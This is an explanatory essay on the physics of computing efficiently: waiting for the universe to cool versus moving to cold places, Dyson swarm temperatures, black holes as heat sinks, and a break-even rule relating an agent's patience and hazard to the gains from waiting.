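They also object that the case for waiting counts error correction as the only source of entropy. It leaves out the friction-like entropy of running at a finite speed, which is inversely proportional to the time per step. If errors occur at a steady rate, a slower step leaves more time for them. The total entropy per step then has the form

a/τ + bτ,

where τ is the time per step, a measures the friction and b measures the errors. The total is lowest when τ = √(a/b), so there is a best speed at which to use a fixed store of negentropy. A colder computer makes fewer errors, which lowers b and makes the best speed slower.

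This criticism is a little harsh, since Sandberg and colleagues also say that an agent should compute slowly to avoid extra waste. But Hanson draws a different conclusion from that point. In the blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, he argues that an agent that wants to run slowly should start as soon as possible, because each step then has more time. He adds that the agent would have to stay fairly active to watch for attacks and respond to them.

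### Can the agent keep its waste heat?

One objection to the reply is that no container is perfect. If an agent erases bits now and stores the heat, some of the heat will leak into the background while it is still warm. The agent can't recover that heat, so it has given up the later gain. Another part of the objection is that if an erasure must be truly reversible, the agent can never act on the result, because doing so would make the erasure impossible to undo.

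The last part rests on a misunderstanding of reversibility. In thermodynamics, a reversible process does not increase total entropy, so the agent never has to undo the erasure or forget what it learned. Hanson answers the rest in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, where he argues that there is no "penalty for early withdrawal" on negentropy that an agent already has. One bit of it corrects one bit of error, whether the agent uses it today or in a trillion years.

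That answer is right for an ideal container, but a very small extra leak would make it wrong. In the example of the two tanks, the 7 × 10^24 early erasures are as many as the agent could get from 20 joules of heat released at 0.3 K. The water holds more than a million joules. If erasing early caused more than 20 extra joules to escape, the agent would end up with fewer erasures in total than if it had waited. For an agent planning to wait until the background reaches its lowest temperature, an extra leak of less than 10^-27 joules would have the same effect.

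The strength of the argument against waiting depends on what the agent is storing. A hot tank beside a cold one loses negentropy whether or not anyone uses it, so the agent has good reason to use it soon. The same is true of a burning star that the agent can't put out. But a cloud of cold hydrogen can sit for a very long time without leaking any heat. If the agent fuses the hydrogen now, it has to keep the resulting heat sealed in for perhaps a trillion years, and any heat that escapes early carries away less entropy than it would in a colder universe. So for stable fuel, the case for waiting still holds unless the agent can build extraordinarily good insulation. Bennett and colleagues list the limits of insulation among the problems they have not addressed.

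### What remains in dispute

Sandberg and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply, but Sandberg and Hanson had argued the same point on a mailing list five years earlier. Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, asked how anyone could reversibly put a bit into the background radiation. He accepted that an agent could store entropy in something other than heat, such as a supply of angular momentum. But he suspected that preparing materials for future error correction would take more free energy now than in the far future, because the universe is warmer now.

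Hanson (2014) answered that a store of negentropy is like a large memory full of zeros. An agent can erase a bit by swapping it for one of the zeros, and can do this at a wide range of temperatures. He thought the strongest limit on timing would come from black holes, because they can hold the most entropy but take a long time to build and then exploit. On that view, an agent might still spend most of its negentropy very late, but for reasons unrelated to the temperature of the sky.

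Sandberg repeats his worry in the 2017 paper, where he and his colleagues say that making a store of negentropy "presumably requires physical work unless it can be found naturally untapped". The 2019 reply is largely about that exception. An agent that had to make fresh zeros by releasing heat into the background would do better to wait, but Bennett and colleagues point out that today's universe already contains vast untapped stores. How long those stores would last depends on how much an agent could reach and how carefully it used them, and neither paper gives a total.

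Bennett and colleagues warn that both the case for waiting and their own reply might also fail in the real far future, because both treat the background as a bath that can absorb any amount of heat, while a finite region contains only a finite number of photons (particles of light). As the radiation thins out, it will also exchange heat with matter more and more slowly. If photons have a tiny mass, that mass would start to matter at the extremely low temperatures needed for the full 10^30 gain. A mass of around 10^-35 electronvolts (a unit of particle mass) would be enough, and experiments have shown only that the mass is below 10^-18 electronvolts.

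Both sides accept that an agent must use up negentropy to correct errors, however efficiently it computes, and that it should compute slowly and take control of matter early. They also agree that a given amount of heat released into the background allows more erasures when the background is colder, so an agent with nothing left but a uniform warm reservoir should wait. They disagree about what the agent should do before it reaches that point. Sandberg and colleagues would have it store nearly everything and sleep, while Bennett and colleagues would have it start computing at once and keep its waste heat for later.

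## The case for computing now, in a cold place or a hot one

The temperature of a computer's surroundings depends on place as well as time. Starlight warms the radiators of any computer near a star, but a computer far from every star can run at a few degrees above absolute zero today. An agent could therefore get part of the benefit of a colder universe by moving instead of waiting. Some researchers expect advanced computers to move to the coldest places available, while others expect them to cluster around stars, as close as they can get without melting. The researchers disagree mostly about whether such an agent would run short of energy or of hardware.

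### Moving away from the stars

At a conference in 1971, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that advanced computers would release their heat into the cosmic background radiation. In 2006, Bradbury and Ćirković, who later co-wrote the aestivation paper, developed this into a "migration hypothesis" in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. They argued that civilizations based on computing would drift towards the edge of the Galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm them. Far from the center, the number of erasures per joule rises as the square root of the distance. The migration would stop where matter becomes too scarce to build with. The argument assumes that advanced civilizations try to process information as efficiently as possible, and Ćirković and Bradbury called this assumption its most controversial part.

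Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, applied the same reasoning to whole galaxies. A civilization could fill its galaxy with artificial dust made of tiny antennas until no starlight escaped directly. The galaxy would then glow just above the temperature of the cosmic microwave background. Lacki searched the Planck satellite's microwave catalog for such objects, effectively covering about three million galaxies, and found none. So nobody nearby seems to be computing this way on that scale, although this is not evidence about what a future AI would do.

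Garrett brings the idea down to a single planetary system. A computer running at the Landauer limit can erase thirty times as many bits per joule at 10 K as at 300 K, and the outer parts of any planetary system are that cold already. A small object orbiting the Sun absorbs light on one side and radiates heat from its whole surface. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, while the heat an object radiates grows as the fourth power of its temperature. The two balance at

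T = 278 K × r^(-1/2),

where r is the distance from the Sun in astronomical units (au), the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Moving a hundred times farther away makes the object ten times colder.

Running colder requires a much larger radiator. A surface at half the temperature radiates only a sixteenth as much heat, so the area needed for each watt grows as T^(-4). The table combines Garrett's figures with values calculated from the same formulas.

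| Distance from the Sun | Temperature | Erasures per joule, compared with 300 K | Two-sided radiator per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 au | 278 K | 1.1 times | 0.0015 m² |
| 100 au | 28 K | 11 times | 14 m² |
| 550 au | 12 K | 25 times | 425 m² |
| 775 au | 10 K | 30 times | 890 m² |

Garrett argues that sunlight could still supply power at 550 au, where it is about 300,000 times weaker than at the Earth, because the panel has to be huge anyway to radiate heat. A panel large enough to radiate a watt at the local temperature is also large enough to collect a watt of sunlight, so the same panel can do both jobs at any distance.

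The sheet could also be very thin. Garrett assumes a film weighing 5 grams per square meter, which is within the range of present solar sails. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. Radiating that much power at 12 K would take a film with about 17 times the area of the Earth's surface, but it would weigh only a fifth as much as Halley's Comet. Using all of the Sun's light at that temperature would take a film with about 40% of Jupiter's mass.

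Garrett estimates that the combined light of other stars keeps such a panel at 3.5 to 4 K in the disk of the Galaxy, even far from any one star. Going on to intergalactic space, at 2.7 K, would increase the erasures per joule by less than 50%, so most of the benefit of migration comes from moving away from the nearest star.

This starlight is also a problem for the plan to wait. Even without the background radiation, starlight would keep an ordinary panel in the Galaxy's disk above 3 K. An agent there would gain very little from the cooling of the background unless it left the Galaxy, reflected the starlight away or waited for the stars to fade. Small red stars can shine for a trillion years or more. Garrett sees them as attractive homes for a patient agent because they release their energy slowly while the background cools.

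### Why scarce hardware favors hot computers

The astronomer Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same physics. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors around a star. Suppose that it captures all of the star's light, whose power is L, and radiates the energy away at temperature T. If T* is the temperature of the star's surface, the largest number of bits the sphere can erase per second is

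r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*).

The middle term is the Landauer limit applied to the star's whole output. The last term is the share of the starlight that an ideal engine can turn into work. The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy per joule than heat flowing into a bath at the same temperature.

In the formula, r rises as T falls, but a colder shell has to be larger because a complete shell must radiate the star's entire output at any temperature. At half the temperature, it needs 16 times the area and, at the same thickness, 16 times the mass. Halving the temperature roughly doubles the number of erasures, so the rate of computation grows only as the fourth root of the mass. An agent that doubles the mass of its shell computes only about 20% faster.

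A shell around the Sun with the radius of the Earth's orbit would run at about 390 K. A shell a hundred times wider would run at 39 K and erase bits a little more than ten times as fast, but it would take 10,000 times as much material. With that much material, an agent could instead build the smaller shell around each of 10,000 stars like the Sun and compute nearly a thousand times as fast as the single large shell.

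The case for computing in a hot place is even stronger if the agent can't yet surround one star. If it moves a single panel from 1 au to 100 au, each joule allows ten times as many erasures, but the panel collects only a ten-thousandth as much light, so the agent computes about a thousandth as fast. Wright finds that the best place for a small amount of hardware is as close to the star as the hardware's materials can withstand.

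Wright also finds no benefit in nesting one shell inside another. Bradbury had proposed a "Matrioshka brain", in which each shell would compute with the waste heat of the shell inside it. At the Landauer limit, the outermost shell alone could perform as many erasures as all the shells together.

Garrett accepts Wright's formulas but questions whether mass would be the limit. Wright asks how much computing per second an agent gets from each kilogram of hardware, while Garrett asks how much it gets in total from each joule. Garrett expects a long-lived civilization to care more about computing per joule, because it builds its radiators once and then saves energy for as long as it uses them. Ćirković and Bradbury also treat energy as the main constraint, with matter setting the outer limit. Sandberg and colleagues go further by assuming an agent with a fixed store of energy and almost unlimited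 time.

An agent could be in each of these positions at different times. When it has just begun to build in space, almost all of the star's light escapes whether or not it computes efficiently, so it has no reason to save energy by running cold and does better to put each new panel where the light is strongest. Once its panels catch most of the light, more hardware near the star mostly shades what is already there. Wright's calculations show that extra mass is then best used to expand the swarm, which also cools it. A growing AI might therefore start hot and become colder, unless it could reach other stars easily enough to keep building small hot swarms.

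Running cold also means longer signal delays. A signal would take about six days to cross a swarm with a radius of 550 au. In *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) report a discussion among about 25 researchers of what very large artificial minds might be like. They suggest that signal delays may matter more than total power for whether such a system acts as one mind or as a loose federation of smaller ones. An AI whose parts must constantly exchange data would have another reason to stay small and hot.

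### Black holes as cold places

Curtis and colleagues also discuss large black holes, mainly as sources of power. Gas falling towards a black hole forms a hot, bright disk, and a swarm of computers could collect the disk's light. A computer could instead release its heat into a black hole that is swallowing very little gas, because such a black hole is far colder than the background.

A black hole's temperature is that of its faint glow, called Hawking radiation. It is about 6 × 10^-8 K for a black hole as massive as the Sun and about 6 × 10^-17 K for one a billion times as massive. If an agent could release heat at the larger hole's temperature, each joule would allow about 4 × 10^16 times as many erasures as it does at 2.7 K.

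The difficulty is that a colder radiator sends heat into the hole more slowly. The radiator also has to be warmer than the hole for heat to flow in at all. Suppose an agent surrounds a black hole of a billion solar masses with a shell that is at 0.27 K on the inside and perfectly reflects the background radiation on the outside. The agent would get ten times as many erasures per joule as at 2.7 K, and by the standard formulas the hole would absorb about 2 × 10^17 watts, slightly more than the Earth receives from the Sun. At 0.027 K, the agent would get a hundred times as many erasures per joule as at 2.7 K, but the hole would absorb only about 2 × 10^13 watts, roughly what humanity uses today.

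This is still a large amount of computing, and the background will not reach 0.027 K for about 70 billion years. But few black holes are that large. The one at the center of the Milky Way has about four million times the Sun's mass and could absorb only about a sixty-thousandth as much heat at the same temperature. The shell would also need extremely good mirrors, because the background delivers about 100 million times as much heat to each square meter of the outside as each square meter of the inside radiates at 0.027 K.

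*Life under a black sun* (Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala, 2016) calculates how much power a planet could get from the temperature difference between a black hole and the rest of the sky, with the background radiation as the hot source and the hole as the cold sink. If the hole looked as large as the Sun does from the Earth, an Earth-sized planet could extract only about 910 watts. On the closest stable orbit around a non-rotating hole, it could get about 200 million watts, partly because its fast motion makes the sky ahead look hotter. Near a rapidly spinning hole, it could get 6.7 billion watts in one example, enough for a small country. At today's background temperature, a black hole is therefore a poor source of power, and is more useful to an agent that brings its own energy and needs somewhere cold to put the heat.

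### Why today's data centers gain little from cold

All of these gains assume computers that run near the Landauer limit, but present AI chips use far more energy than that. Nvidia's B200, which is widely used in AI data centers, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform about 2.2 × 10^15 sixteen-bit arithmetic operations per second. That is roughly 4.5 × 10^-13 joules per operation, or about 150 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at room temperature. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because each operation erases many bits. If each erases a thousand, which is only a rough guess, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum energy.

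Because of this gap, cooling a chip would not reduce its energy use in proportion to the temperature. The energy needed to switch a transistor depends mainly on the voltage and the amount of charge moved, and much of the chip's remaining energy goes into carrying data between the processor and memory. A B200 that still worked at 10 K would not do thirty times as much work per joule. Cooling does save some energy, because cold transistors leak less current and cold wires have less resistance, but these savings come from the chip's design and not from Landauer's formula.

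A data center on Earth needs cooling mainly to stop its chips from overheating. Building in a cold climate reduces the need for fans and chillers, which can lower the electricity bill. But even a computer at the Landauer limit would do only about 9% more computation per joule by releasing its heat into air at 275 K instead of 300 K. Refrigerating the chips does not lower the minimum total energy either. At 4.2 K, where some superconducting circuits run, even an ideal refrigerator in a 300 K room needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat. To be worthwhile, a superconducting computer on Earth has to save more energy than its refrigeration uses. Garrett calculates that in the outer solar system, beyond about 9 au, the best-known high-temperature superconductors would work without refrigeration.

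Several companies want to put data centers in orbit. Garrett describes these plans, such as Google's Project Suncatcher, as perhaps the first step in the migration towards the cold. Orbit offers nearly constant sunlight, but however cold its surroundings, a computer there has no air or water to carry its heat away as it would on Earth. It can only radiate the heat, as Curtis and colleagues point out. A data center using a billion watts would need more than a square kilometer of two-sided radiator at 300 K, even ignoring the heat the panels absorb from the Sun and the Earth.

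At 12 K, the same data center would need about 425,000 square kilometers of radiator, roughly the area of California, all of it shielded from sunlight. Running the radiators at 350 K would instead cut their original area nearly in half. Every kilogram has to be launched, so designers of orbital data centers have good reason to run the radiators as hot as the chips allow. This is the situation Wright describes, in which hardware is scarce and sunlight is plentiful.

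### How much cold is available without waiting

For a computer at the Landauer limit, the gains compare as follows. All of them are relative to releasing heat at 300 K.

| Where or when the heat is released | Temperature | Gain in erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|
| About 775 au from the Sun, now | 10 K | 30 |
| Between the stars of the Galaxy, now | 3.5–4 K | About 80 |
| Between galaxies, now | 2.7 K | About 110 |
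| Into a black hole of a billion solar masses, now | 0.027 K at the radiator | About 11,000 |
| Into the background, after more than a trillion years | About 3 × 10^-30 K | About 10^32 |

An agent that moves can therefore gain a factor of about a hundred without waiting, or about ten thousand if it can reach and enclose a very large black hole. These gains are a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum, but they come far sooner. At the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, hardware would take a little over 200 years to travel 775 au from the Sun and gain the factor of 30. An agent at 2.7 K would have to wait about 50 billion years to gain another factor of 30 from the cooling of the background alone.

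The value of either gain also depends on what resources the agent has left. As Bennett and colleagues argue, one bit of negentropy erases one bit at any temperature, so cold helps only when the agent releases heat into its surroundings. With present chips, closing the gap to the Landauer limit would bring roughly a thousand times the gain of moving from 300 K to 3 K, without requiring a colder environment.

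An agent that wants the largest gains has to both move somewhere colder and wait. A panel at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star will stay near 278 K for as long as the star shines, however cold the sky behind it becomes.

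## How patient and how safe an agent would have to be

Even if Sandberg and colleagues are right that an agent that waits long enough can erase 10^30 times as many bits with each joule, the agent could still do worse by waiting. It may care less about computing done in a trillion years than about computing done today, or it may lose its stored resources before it can use them. Both losses compound from year to year, as the gain from cooling does, so a single formula can compare the losses with the gain.

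### The break-even rule

While the background cools, the number of bits a joule can erase grows as e^(Ht), where H is the expansion rate of the universe and t is the length of the wait. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the agent values a later benefit less than the same benefit now. The hazard rate, h, is the yearly probability that it loses its stored resources, its plan or itself. A benefit t years away is therefore worth e^(-rt) as much as one today, and the agent has a chance of e^(-ht) of being able to collect it. Multiplying the three gives

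expected payoff ∝ e^(Ht) × e^(-rt) × e^(-ht) = e^((H - r - h)t).

If r + h is less than H, the payoff keeps growing, so the agent should wait until the cooling stops. If r + h is greater than H, each year of waiting lowers the payoff, so the agent should start at once. As long as the rates stay constant, a short wait is never the best choice.

A gain of 10^30 over 1.4 trillion years makes H about 5 × 10^-11 a year. Impatience and danger together must therefore stay below about one part in 20 billion a year. The aestivation paper also gives a figure of 270 billion years to reach 10^-8 K, which implies an H of about 7 × 10^-11, but the difference is too small to matter here. The rule and the worked figures below are original calculations, not results from the paper.

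The table applies the rule to the full wait of 1.4 trillion years. The last column gives the chance that the store survives if the whole rate is hazard and the agent is perfectly patient.

| Combined rate, r + h, per year | Payoff compared with spending now | Chance of survival if it is all hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10^30 times as much | Certain |
| One in a trillion | 2.5 × 10^29 times as much | 25% |
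| One in 100 billion | 8 × 10^23 times as much | About one in a million |
| One in 25 billion | About 500,000 times as much | 5 × 10^-25 |
| One in 20 billion | Close to break-even (0.4 times as much) | 4 × 10^-31 |
| One in 10 billion | 2 × 10^-31 times as much | 2 × 10^-61 |
| One in a billion | About 10^-578 times as much | About 10^-608 |

A discount rate of 1% a year would be low for a person or a company. At that rate, the value of computing done after the full wait shrinks to a decimal with about six billion zeros after the point. Multiplying it by 10^30 removes only thirty of those zeros. The agent would wait for a 10^30-fold gain only if the gain arrived within about 6,900 years. In that time the background cools by about one part in three million.

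An agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of being destroyed each year would have a 99.9995% chance of lasting 5,000 years, roughly the length of recorded history. Over 1.4 trillion years, though, it should expect about 1,400 events that would each be enough to destroy it. Its annual risk would have to be 20 times lower for waiting to break even.

Even the break-even hazard is a lenient limit, because it is based only on the average outcome. At a hazard of one in 100 billion a year, the average gain is enormous, but all of it comes from the one chance in a million that the store survives. An agent that wants an even chance of using its store after the full wait needs a hazard below about one in two trillion a year. For the same chance at a smaller gain, a factor of about 360,000, it would have to wait about 260 billion years at the cooling rate used here and would need a hazard below about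 one in 370 billion a year.

A single large risk reduces the expected payoff much less than a small risk that never ends. If an agent has a 50% chance of being destroyed in its first thousand years and is perfectly safe afterwards, it loses half its expected payoff, and 14 billion years of cooling make up for that. Sandberg and colleagues accept that a civilization still endangering itself has good reason to discount the far future, but add that the size of the possible gain makes it more important to remove those dangers early. The rule supports this, since cutting the yearly hazard by one chance in a trillion over the full wait multiplies the expected payoff by about four.

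### Would a mature agent be impatient?

The aestivation paper gives several reasons to expect very low discount rates. One is that people often discount the future because they may not live to see it. The paper argues that a mature, expanding civilization would have reduced its risks to a minimum, so it would have little reason left to discount. This correctly counts part of the discount rate as hazard, but it does not show that the hazard is below one in 20 billion.

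They also suggest a selection effect. Projects such as interstellar travel take so long that impatient civilizations may never attempt them, which would leave only patient ones acting on the largest scales. This is weaker evidence that an AI would be patient, because it might get its start in space from a company that wanted a return within decades, and its time preference would depend on how people had trained it.

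They also argue that an advanced civilization has already "seen it all" and would miss little by sleeping through the present era. It could also leave some explorers awake to report what they found. This argument applies to an agent that values novelty or knowledge, but it gives no reason to wait to an agent that wants to help people alive now.

Their most philosophical argument comes from John Broome, who distinguishes between commodities and the well-being they produce. It makes sense to discount the price of a commodity, because a sack of rice planted today can become several sacks later, but it may not make sense to count a person's happiness for less because it happens later. In the break-even rule, the joule is the commodity, and the factor e^(Ht) already accounts for its growing usefulness. The discount rate r applies to the computing itself, or to whatever is good about it, so an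 agent persuaded by Broome would set r to zero. But this argument is about how an agent should value the future, and a capable AI could understand it without being moved by it.

An agent's willingness to wait also depends on the shape of its discounting. The rule assumes exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same proportion every year. Psychologists often find that people's choices fit a hyperbolic curve better, in which value after t years falls as 1/(1 + kt). If k is 1% a year, a benefit after 1.4 trillion years is worth about one 14-billionth of the same benefit today, so an agent offered a gain of 10^30 would choose the full wait over spending now.

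But a hyperbolic agent would not keep to this plan. After about 960 billion years, with 440 billion still to go, the rest of the wait would no longer seem worth it, and the agent would start using its resources. If it could foresee this, it would not wait at all. An agent that expects to start next year does better to start this year, because one year of cooling gains it far less than the 1% it loses by the delay. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the present. The agent could therefore wait only if it could bind itself, for instance by locking away its resources or by pausing itself with a timer it could not reset.

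### Pausing helps with impatience but not with danger

Pausing is also the authors' most practical answer to ordinary discounting. If an agent discounts by the time it experiences, a trillion years switched off adds no discount. The authors say this works only if the agent isn't giving up other goods in the meantime.

To see how much slowing down is enough, let f be the agent's speed as a fraction of normal. Its impatience now adds only r × f per calendar year, so waiting pays if

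r × f + h < H.

With a discount rate of 1% and no hazard, f must be below 5 × 10^-9, so the agent could think for at most about one second every six years. It would experience about 7,000 years during the full wait. Stopping completely would be better, but it would not be necessary.

Some goals rule out waiting. An agent that wants to cure a disease as soon as possible, or to earn more than a market rate of interest, cares how much time passes in the world, not how much it experiences, so pausing would only delay it.

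The hazard h is not multiplied by f, because collisions, decaying hardware and attacks by rivals come at the same rate per calendar year whether or not the agent is awake. If an agent with a 1% discount rate and a hazard of one in a billion a year pauses completely, its impatience no longer matters, but its chance of surviving until the end of the wait is still about 10^-608.

Pausing may even increase the danger, because a paused agent cannot respond to anything unexpected, though it also cannot make a disastrous mistake or start a war. The net effect depends on what the agent leaves running to protect itself, which is why Sandberg and colleagues propose automated guards.

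### What backup copies can protect

Extra copies can reduce the hazard from accidents to almost nothing, provided that something replaces the copies that fail. Suppose that accidents destroy each copy about once in a million years, and that the others take a thousand years to notice the loss and build a replacement. With n copies, the yearly chance of losing all of them together is roughly

n × 10^-6 × (10^-3)^(n - 1).

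For three copies this is 3 × 10^-12, which is below the break-even point. For four it is 4 × 10^-15, which gives the agent a better than 99% chance of surviving 1.4 trillion years. Without replacements, no practical number of copies would last that long.

The calculation assumes that accidents strike each copy independently. Suppose instead that one loss in a thousand has a cause that affects every copy, such as a shared design flaw. However many copies the agent makes, it then faces a hazard of one in a billion a year, which is 20 times too high. Spreading the copies across different galaxy clusters would protect them from local disasters, but once the expansion of space had isolated the clusters, copies in one could not replace those lost in another.

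An agent can copy its mind and plans but not its fuel. Dividing the fuel among a thousand sites stops one disaster from taking everything, but the average loss stays the same. If each site has a one-in-a-billion chance of being lost each year, almost nothing will remain after a trillion years.

Matter left alone is very stable. A star like the Sun radiates away 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, or about 7 × 10^-14 of its mass a year. That is about 700 times below the break-even rate, as long as the agent can eventually turn the remaining mass into energy. Sandberg and colleagues also note that galaxies lose their stars as the stars scatter off one another, but this takes about 10^19 years. The main threat to the fuel is therefore that someone else, or the agent's own guards, will use it.

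The guards could do this because their goals had changed. Random errors in a stored copy of a goal are easy to correct by comparing it with other copies. Changes that come from learning are harder to prevent. To handle situations nobody foresaw, a guard must be able to revise its beliefs, and a revised belief can change how it interprets its instructions. For example, it might conclude that the sleeping agent would have wanted to wake early, or that it no longer counts as the same agent.

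If a guard decides to spend the store, the store is lost as far as the agent's original goals are concerned. The yearly probability of this is therefore part of h, and it too must stay below one in 20 billion. Requiring many guards to agree before acting would stop one that had drifted by itself, but not a whole group that had learned the same thing from the same events. Simpler guards would have less room to change, but they would be worse at dealing with surprises. Nobody has kept a learning system's goals fixed for even a thousand years, so there is no good basis for estimating this hazard.

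### Whether the universe will cool as expected

The exponential cooling in the rule depends on dark energy staying constant, and the evidence on that shifted in 2026. The strongest earlier sign of change, at 4.2 standard deviations, relied on supernovae (exploding stars) observed by the Dark Energy Survey. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Supernovae Unite* that recalibrating those observations reduced the figure to about 3.2. They then merged the survey's supernovae with another large collection, for a total of 2,884, and combined them with galaxy maps and the background radiation. They found a 3.3 standard deviation preference for changing dark energy. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes a theory for its extra adjustable numbers, shows only a weak preference.

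The signal is weaker without supernovae, but it remains. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dark Energy Survey's full six years of data, including measurements of how galaxies cluster and how their gravity bends light. Combined with outside data, the survey's data differ from constant dark energy by 3.0 standard deviations, or 2.6 without the supernovae. Alone, the survey's data differ by 2.2 standard deviations.

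Cosmologists disagree about how to read this evidence. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the expansion is not behaving as expected. George Efstathiou of the University of Cambridge is confident that this interpretation is wrong. The European space telescope Euclid should provide an important new test. According to Aussel (2026), in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*, Euclid's first large catalogs came out in November 2026, but the data products needed for cosmology will follow only in June 2027.

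Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its density. If w is exactly -1, the density of dark energy never changes. If w is above -1, dark energy thins out as space expands, and if w is below -1, it becomes denser. In the best fit of Camilleri and colleagues, w is about -0.86 today and was about -1.16 when distances in the universe were half what they are now. If this fit is right, dark energy was growing denser in the past and is thinning out now, which could lead to several different futures.

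If dark energy fades to nothing, the universe will keep cooling forever, and Sandberg and colleagues would have the agent wait even longer. But the universe's expansion would also keep slowing. When the universe is a trillion years old, H would be about 7 × 10^-13 a year, so an agent still waiting then would have to be about 75 times safer and more patient than the original rule demands. An agent with a combined rate of one in a trillion a year should stop waiting when the universe is about 670 billion years old.

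The universe could also recollapse if dark energy fades and leaves behind something that pulls space together. In *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), Luu, Qiu and Tye fit a model that combines a very light particle, the axion, with a negative cosmological constant. In their best fit, the universe stops expanding in about 11 billion years and collapses completely in about 20 billion. Distances grow by a factor of only 1.69, so the background would cool to about 1.6 K and then warm again. Waiting would gain the agent less than a factor of two. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) also find a 93.8% preference, within one model, for a transition that could end in collapse. Both results depend heavily on the model and predate the supernova recalibration that weakened the case that dark energy changes over time.

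If w stays below -1, the density of dark energy becomes infinite after a finite time and tears everything apart in a **Big Rip**. Distant points lose contact before the end, according to *Phantom Energy and Cosmic Doomsday* (Caldwell, Kamionkowski and Weinberg, 2003), so a computer as wide as a supercluster would break into isolated pieces. By the paper's formula, if w is -1.1, points 326 million light-years apart can no longer exchange signals once about 2.5 billion years remain.

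Sandberg and colleagues say that for plausible values of w a Big Rip is so distant that aestivation still makes sense. That is true of a shorter wait, but the full wait needs w to be remarkably close to -1. Scherrer and Trivedi (2026), in *Apocalypse When?*, give the standard formula for a constant w:

t_rip = t_m × w/(1 + w),

where t_m is the age of the universe when matter and dark energy had equal densities, about ten billion years. If w is -1.1, the rip comes about 100 billion years from now. Even if w is -1.01, it comes after about a trillion years, before the full wait is over. To leave 1.4 trillion years, w must lie within about 0.7% of -1.

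The recent data do not point to a rip, even though w appears to have been below -1 in the past. Mishra (2026), in *Effective Phantom Dark Energy*, explains that astronomers measure the expansion, subtract the expected effect of matter and call the rest dark energy. If gravity works slightly differently from the standard theory, or if dark matter and dark energy exchange energy, w can appear to be below -1 without any substance that would cause a rip. The inferred value of w also rises above -1 in recent times.

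### How much cosmology adds to the hazard

An agent could treat its doubts about cosmology as a single risk, and even a large single risk leaves a huge expected gain from waiting. If the agent thinks the universe has a 99% chance of recollapsing, the expected gain from the full wait falls only from 10^30 to 10^28. An agent that simply maximizes expected computation would still plan to wait, but others may reasonably refuse to risk everything on a 1% chance.

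In most of these futures the agent would also have plenty of warning. A recollapse begins with billions of years of slowing expansion, and an agent that kept watching could start using its store when it saw the slowdown. The new deadline would force it to use energy faster and therefore run hotter, but it would not lose the store. An agent that is unsure about the future of the universe therefore has a good reason to use a little energy early to find out.

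An end that comes without warning is more serious, because it adds to h every year. Scherrer and Trivedi explain that telescopes measure dark energy with light that left its source long ago, so they would not detect a sudden change that began recently. The orbits of the planets provide a more up-to-date test. From these they calculate that a Big Rip is more than 30 years away, assuming that the dark energy already observed is what would cause it. They consider such an imminent rip unlikely, but no cosmological observation excludes it.

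The age of the universe is also weak evidence that the hazard is low enough. If some unknown process had a one-in-20-billion chance of destroying everything each year, the universe would still have had a 50% chance of surviving the 13.8 billion years so far, and nobody would be around to observe the cases in which it hadn't. The historical record is too short to establish that an agent's hazard is below the break-even rate, so the agent would need a very well-tested theory of physics to do so.

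### Waiting for better computers

The same rule applies to a person with a large calculation to run, who can buy a computer today or wait for a faster one. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out the best choice in a partly humorous 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*.

They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take N months on today's machine, and the buyer waits s months before starting, it finishes after

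s + N × 2^(-s/18) months.

The total time, waiting plus computing, is shortest when the buyer waits s = 26 × ln(N/26) months. Here N is the number of months the job would take on a machine bought today, and 26 months is the time in which computing power grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. A job that would take less than 26 months should start immediately. For a longer job, the buyer should wait until a new machine could finish it in 26 months. For example, the best wait for a 41.2-month job is about a year, and the job then finishes about three months sooner than if it had started immediately.

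Andrew Kennedy applied similar reasoning to interstellar travel in 2006, in what he called the wait calculation. If spacecraft keep improving, a later ship may overtake an earlier one, but eventually each extra year of waiting shortens the journey by less than a year. A ship that leaves at that point arrives before ships that leave earlier or later. Voyager 1 would need about 75,000 years to travel the distance to the nearest star. If speeds grew by 1% a year from Voyager 1's, the best plan would be to wait about 660 years and then travel for about 100 years.

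The research organization Epoch AI used the same idea in 2022 to estimate the longest sensible training run for an AI model. A developer with a fixed release date can start early on worse hardware or late on better hardware. If computing improves at a rate g, a run of length L does work proportional to L × e^(-gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Accounting for improvements in both algorithms and chips, Epoch AI concluded that training runs should last no more than about 14 to 15 months, because a competitor that started later would overtake a longer run.

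Suppose the computing that AI chips do per joule improves by 40% a year, close to what Epoch AI has estimated for leading chips, so that g is about 0.34 a year. An agent with a fixed store of energy could then have a discount rate of 5% and a yearly hazard of 10% and still gain by waiting. After five years, each joule would do 5.4 times as much computing. After allowing for impatience and risk, that would be worth about 2.5 times as much to the agent as using the joule immediately. The break-even rate is about seven billion times higher than for cosmic cooling.

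If the agent has a fixed supply of power instead, better efficiency means faster computing, and the formula from 1999 applies. A calculation that would take ten years on today's chips would finish soonest if it started in about 3.6 years. Including the wait, it would take 6.6 years.

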